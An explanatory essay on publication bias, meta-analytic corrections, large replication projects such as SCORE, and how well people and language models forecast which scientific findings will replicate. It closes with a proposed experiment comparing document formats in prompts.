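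A much larger survey, *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2024), applied a statistical correction to more than 68,000 meta-analyses. The table gives the median effect size in standard deviations and the median probability that there was any effect.

| Field | Effect before correction | Effect after | Probability of an effect before | Probability after |
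|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.20 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 29.7% |
| Environmental sciences | 0.62 | 0.43 | 99.8% | 70.7% |
| Psychology | 0.37 | 0.26 | 98.9% | 55.7% |
| Medicine | 0.24 | 0.13 | 38.0% | 29.7% |

Bartoš and colleagues conclude that medicine has the least bias, but the ranking of fields depends on the measure. The small change in the probability of an effect in medicine fits their conclusion. However, the median effect fell by 46% in medicine and by only 30% in psychology.

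The corrected figures may still be too high. In psychology, the correction reduced the median effect by less than a third, whereas the large replications in Kvarven's comparison found effects about two-thirds smaller than the meta-analyses did. The 15 topics in that comparison may not be typical, since researchers tend to organise large replications of famous and disputed findings. Even so, such corrections depend on assumptions that can fail, as Andrews and Kasy showed.

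### Replications

Replications add new data, so they can expose a lucky result that a meta-analysis would only average in. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published studies. According to The New York Times (2026), the repeated studies matched the original result 39% of the time, and fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments were successfully replicated in a later project. According to the blog Replication Index, the 2015 project confirmed only 25% of the significant results in social psychology.

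The replications of 164 social science papers mentioned earlier, about half of which succeeded, were part of SCORE, a US defence research programme. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% under 13 definitions of success. The lowest rate came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's confidence interval. The highest came from pooling the original study with the replication, which counts a biased original result as evidence for its own replication.

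Replicated studies are also a selected group. SCORE began with a random sample of papers from well-known journals, but researchers could repeat only the studies they had the money, skills and interest for. They started on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample and 35% of the completed replications, while education fell from 11% to 8%. Nobody knows whether the studies that were too expensive to repeat would have replicated more or less often.

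SCORE replicated only positive claims, so it could expose false positives but not real effects that the original researchers had missed. Its success rate of about half applies to positive claims in prominent journals, so it is the wrong base rate for a new hypothesis.

Organised projects report the replications they complete, but a researcher working alone may publish one mainly when it overturns a famous result. A collection of such papers would make science look less reliable than it is. Small changes in method can also change a replication's result. Lewis and colleagues describe a study of how people learn categories, in which the original effect was 1.49 and the first replication found 0.17. After the team removed several minor differences from the original method, a later attempt found 0.71. A successful replication doesn't prove the original finding, because the new study can repeat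 a flaw in the old one's design.

### Imitating the format

Suppose a user writes the title of a registered report, describes a planned experiment and asks a model to continue with the results. The model might have learned only that registered reports succeed less often than other papers. If it reports success 44% of the time for every hypothesis, and 44% of the hypotheses do succeed, its forecasts have a Brier score of 0.246. If it reports success 96% of the time, as in ordinary papers, the score is 0.517. The registered report title therefore more than halves the error, even though the model can't distinguish the hypotheses that will succeed from those that will fail.

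Copying an average would also mislead the user about a hypothesis that is more or less likely than average. For example, hardly anyone doubts that people react more slowly after a night without sleep. A model that gave this hypothesis a 44% chance because of the header would be less accurate than one that ignored the header.

But the header could be more useful if the model already has an estimate for the particular case. Suppose it assigns one hypothesis a 20% chance of a positive result and another a 70% chance. If ordinary journals are ten times as likely to publish positive results as null ones, a perfect imitation of an ordinary paper will report success 71% of the time for the first hypothesis and 96% for the second. Registered reports don't have this filter, so an imitation of one should report success 20% and 70% of the time. The header adds no information about either hypothesis,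 but it makes the model's estimates easier to read from its output.

A user would have to generate many reports to see these percentages. The advantage also disappears if the model treats authors' choice of this format as a sign that the hypothesis is doubtful and lowers its estimate.

The other formats raise similar problems. An invented meta-analysis may report 40 studies and a narrow confidence interval, although nobody has pooled any data. The header of a replication is evidence that someone thought the original result was worth repeating, which could lead the model to predict either a famous effect or a failure.

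### Retrieving real documents

Finding a real replication provides new data about a claim, so it can justify changing the claim's estimated probability in a way that a prompt imitating a replication can't. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true and a large replication with 95% power finds no effect, that chance falls to 5%.

The main limitation is that there is often no replication to retrieve. SCORE drew claims from 3,900 papers and replicated claims from 164 of those papers, or about 4%. An assistant that finds no replication of a claim has learned very little about it, and shouldn't treat the absence as support.

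An assistant also has to judge what kind of failure it has found. Lee proposes sorting failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with null results, and cases where nobody can tell which. A null result is much stronger evidence against a modest effect if it comes from a study of 3,000 people than from one of 30. Lee expects models to forecast better when someone labels failures this way, but hasn't tested it.

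### Asking a model to correct for bias

A user can instead give the assistant ordinary papers and tell it to allow for publication bias, but the assistant could defend corrections of very different sizes. For a typical psychology meta-analysis with an effect of 0.37, the correction by Bartoš and colleagues gives about 0.26, while dividing by three, in line with Kvarven's comparison, gives about 0.12.

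Any average correction will also be wrong for most individual claims. Suppose half the effects in a field are as large as reported and the other half are zero. Halving every reported effect would give the right average, but every individual estimate would be wrong. Some documents also need no correction, or have already had one. For example, an assistant that took the corrected figure of 0.07 for economics and applied the same proportional cut again would get about 0.02.

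General instructions to be sceptical may have little effect. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data behind published studies and had it test each paper's main claim. They also tried a prompt that encouraged it to support the claim and one that encouraged a critical test. The share of studies in which its estimate came very close to the published effect differed by only four percentage points between these two prompts.

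People had reanalysed 82 of the same studies. Claude's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' estimates. It also reached the paper's conclusion in 95% of these studies, compared with 83% for the people. The model may have stayed too close to the paper, though Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the people were free to choose their own methods, while the model's task was narrower. Giving the model only the abstract made little difference, so copying details from the methods section doesn't explain the agreement. Reanalysis can't correct for publication bias in any case, because a lucky result is still in the data.

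### Forecasting which findings will replicate

To correct a particular claim, a model has to judge whether the claim is likely to hold up. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that three early automated systems built for SCORE could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

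The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated the replications, then held a public competition in three rounds. According to its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use language models or any other automated method. The table shows the results for each team's best set of forecasts. Its last column shows how much more often claims in the top fifth of forecasts replicated than claims in the bottom fifth.

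| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat a constant forecast of 50% | Claims that replicated | Top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 46% | 32 points |

Before the second round, the teams received the first round's outcomes to train on. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median chance of ranking a successful claim above a failed one then rose moderately, from 53% to 66%. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, forecasts for failed claims were still too high, centring on about 50%. Choosing each team's best set of forecasts after seeing the outcomes also slightly inflates the results.

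The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have expected the same success rate as in the earlier rounds, which was about ten points too high for this one. An error of that size in every forecast adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. That could push a team from just below the benchmark of 0.25 to just above it, but it can't explain the scores of teams that did much worse. With only 41 claims, chance may explain some of the poor scores. The teams' ability to rank claims held up better than their probabilities did when the subject changed.

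Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained simple trading programs on the outcomes of 402 replications. The programs then bet on 30 new replications in a simulated market, where the price serves as a forecast. When only the programs traded, they predicted success for all 30, according to a review on PREreview. Training on past replications evidently did not enable them to identify likely failures. Forecasts were usually as good or better when human traders were added, except in marketing and education.

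Language models can also forecast a replication by simulating its participants. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology studies with known replication results, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best clearly usable result came from Mistral 7B, whose reported scores imply that it was correct for 8 of the 11 studies it could simulate. Predicting that every study would replicate would have been correct for seven.

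At low temperatures, the simulated participants gave nearly identical answers, which produced effects as large as 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2. The models' training data may also have included reports of these replications, since the results came out in 2018.

In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that people could predict the outcomes of replications of classic psychology studies to some extent, but that running the replications was much more informative.

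### A test of the format itself

These studies show that automated forecasts can contain some information about whether a study will replicate, but they don't compare document formats. A direct test would need several hundred experiments that finish after a model's training ends and whose results will be made public whatever they are. Newly accepted registered reports or survey experiments from an archive like TESS would be suitable.

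Every prompt would give the model the same hypothesis and methods, under the header of an ordinary article, a registered report, a registry entry or a replication, or under no header. Half of the prompts would also include real documents about related experiments, and half would include an instruction to correct for publication bias. Researchers would generate about a hundred results for each combination and count how many were positive. They would have to remove any registry field that reveals how a study ended. Meta-analyses need a separate test, in which the model predicts a pooled effect and researchers compare it with the result of a large replication.

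The experiments should come from two groups, one in which about 30% of hypotheses succeed and another in which about 80% do. The model's input shouldn't indicate which group a hypothesis comes from.

| What the registered report header does | Predicted success, 30% group | Predicted success, 80% group | Ranking of hypotheses within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model copy the format's average | About 44% | About 44% | No better |
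| Removes the publication filter from the model's own estimates | Closer to 30% | Closer to 80% | About the same |
| Leads the model to use more of what it knows | Closer to 30% | Closer to 80% | Better |

The second row assumes the model already has reasonable estimates. Running the test on a base model and on the assistant made from it would show whether post-training changes the answer. The margin of error on a model's accuracy would be about 15 percentage points either way with 41 experiments, the number in the competition's third round, and about five with 400. Comparisons between headers would be even more precise, because every header would be tested on the same experiments.
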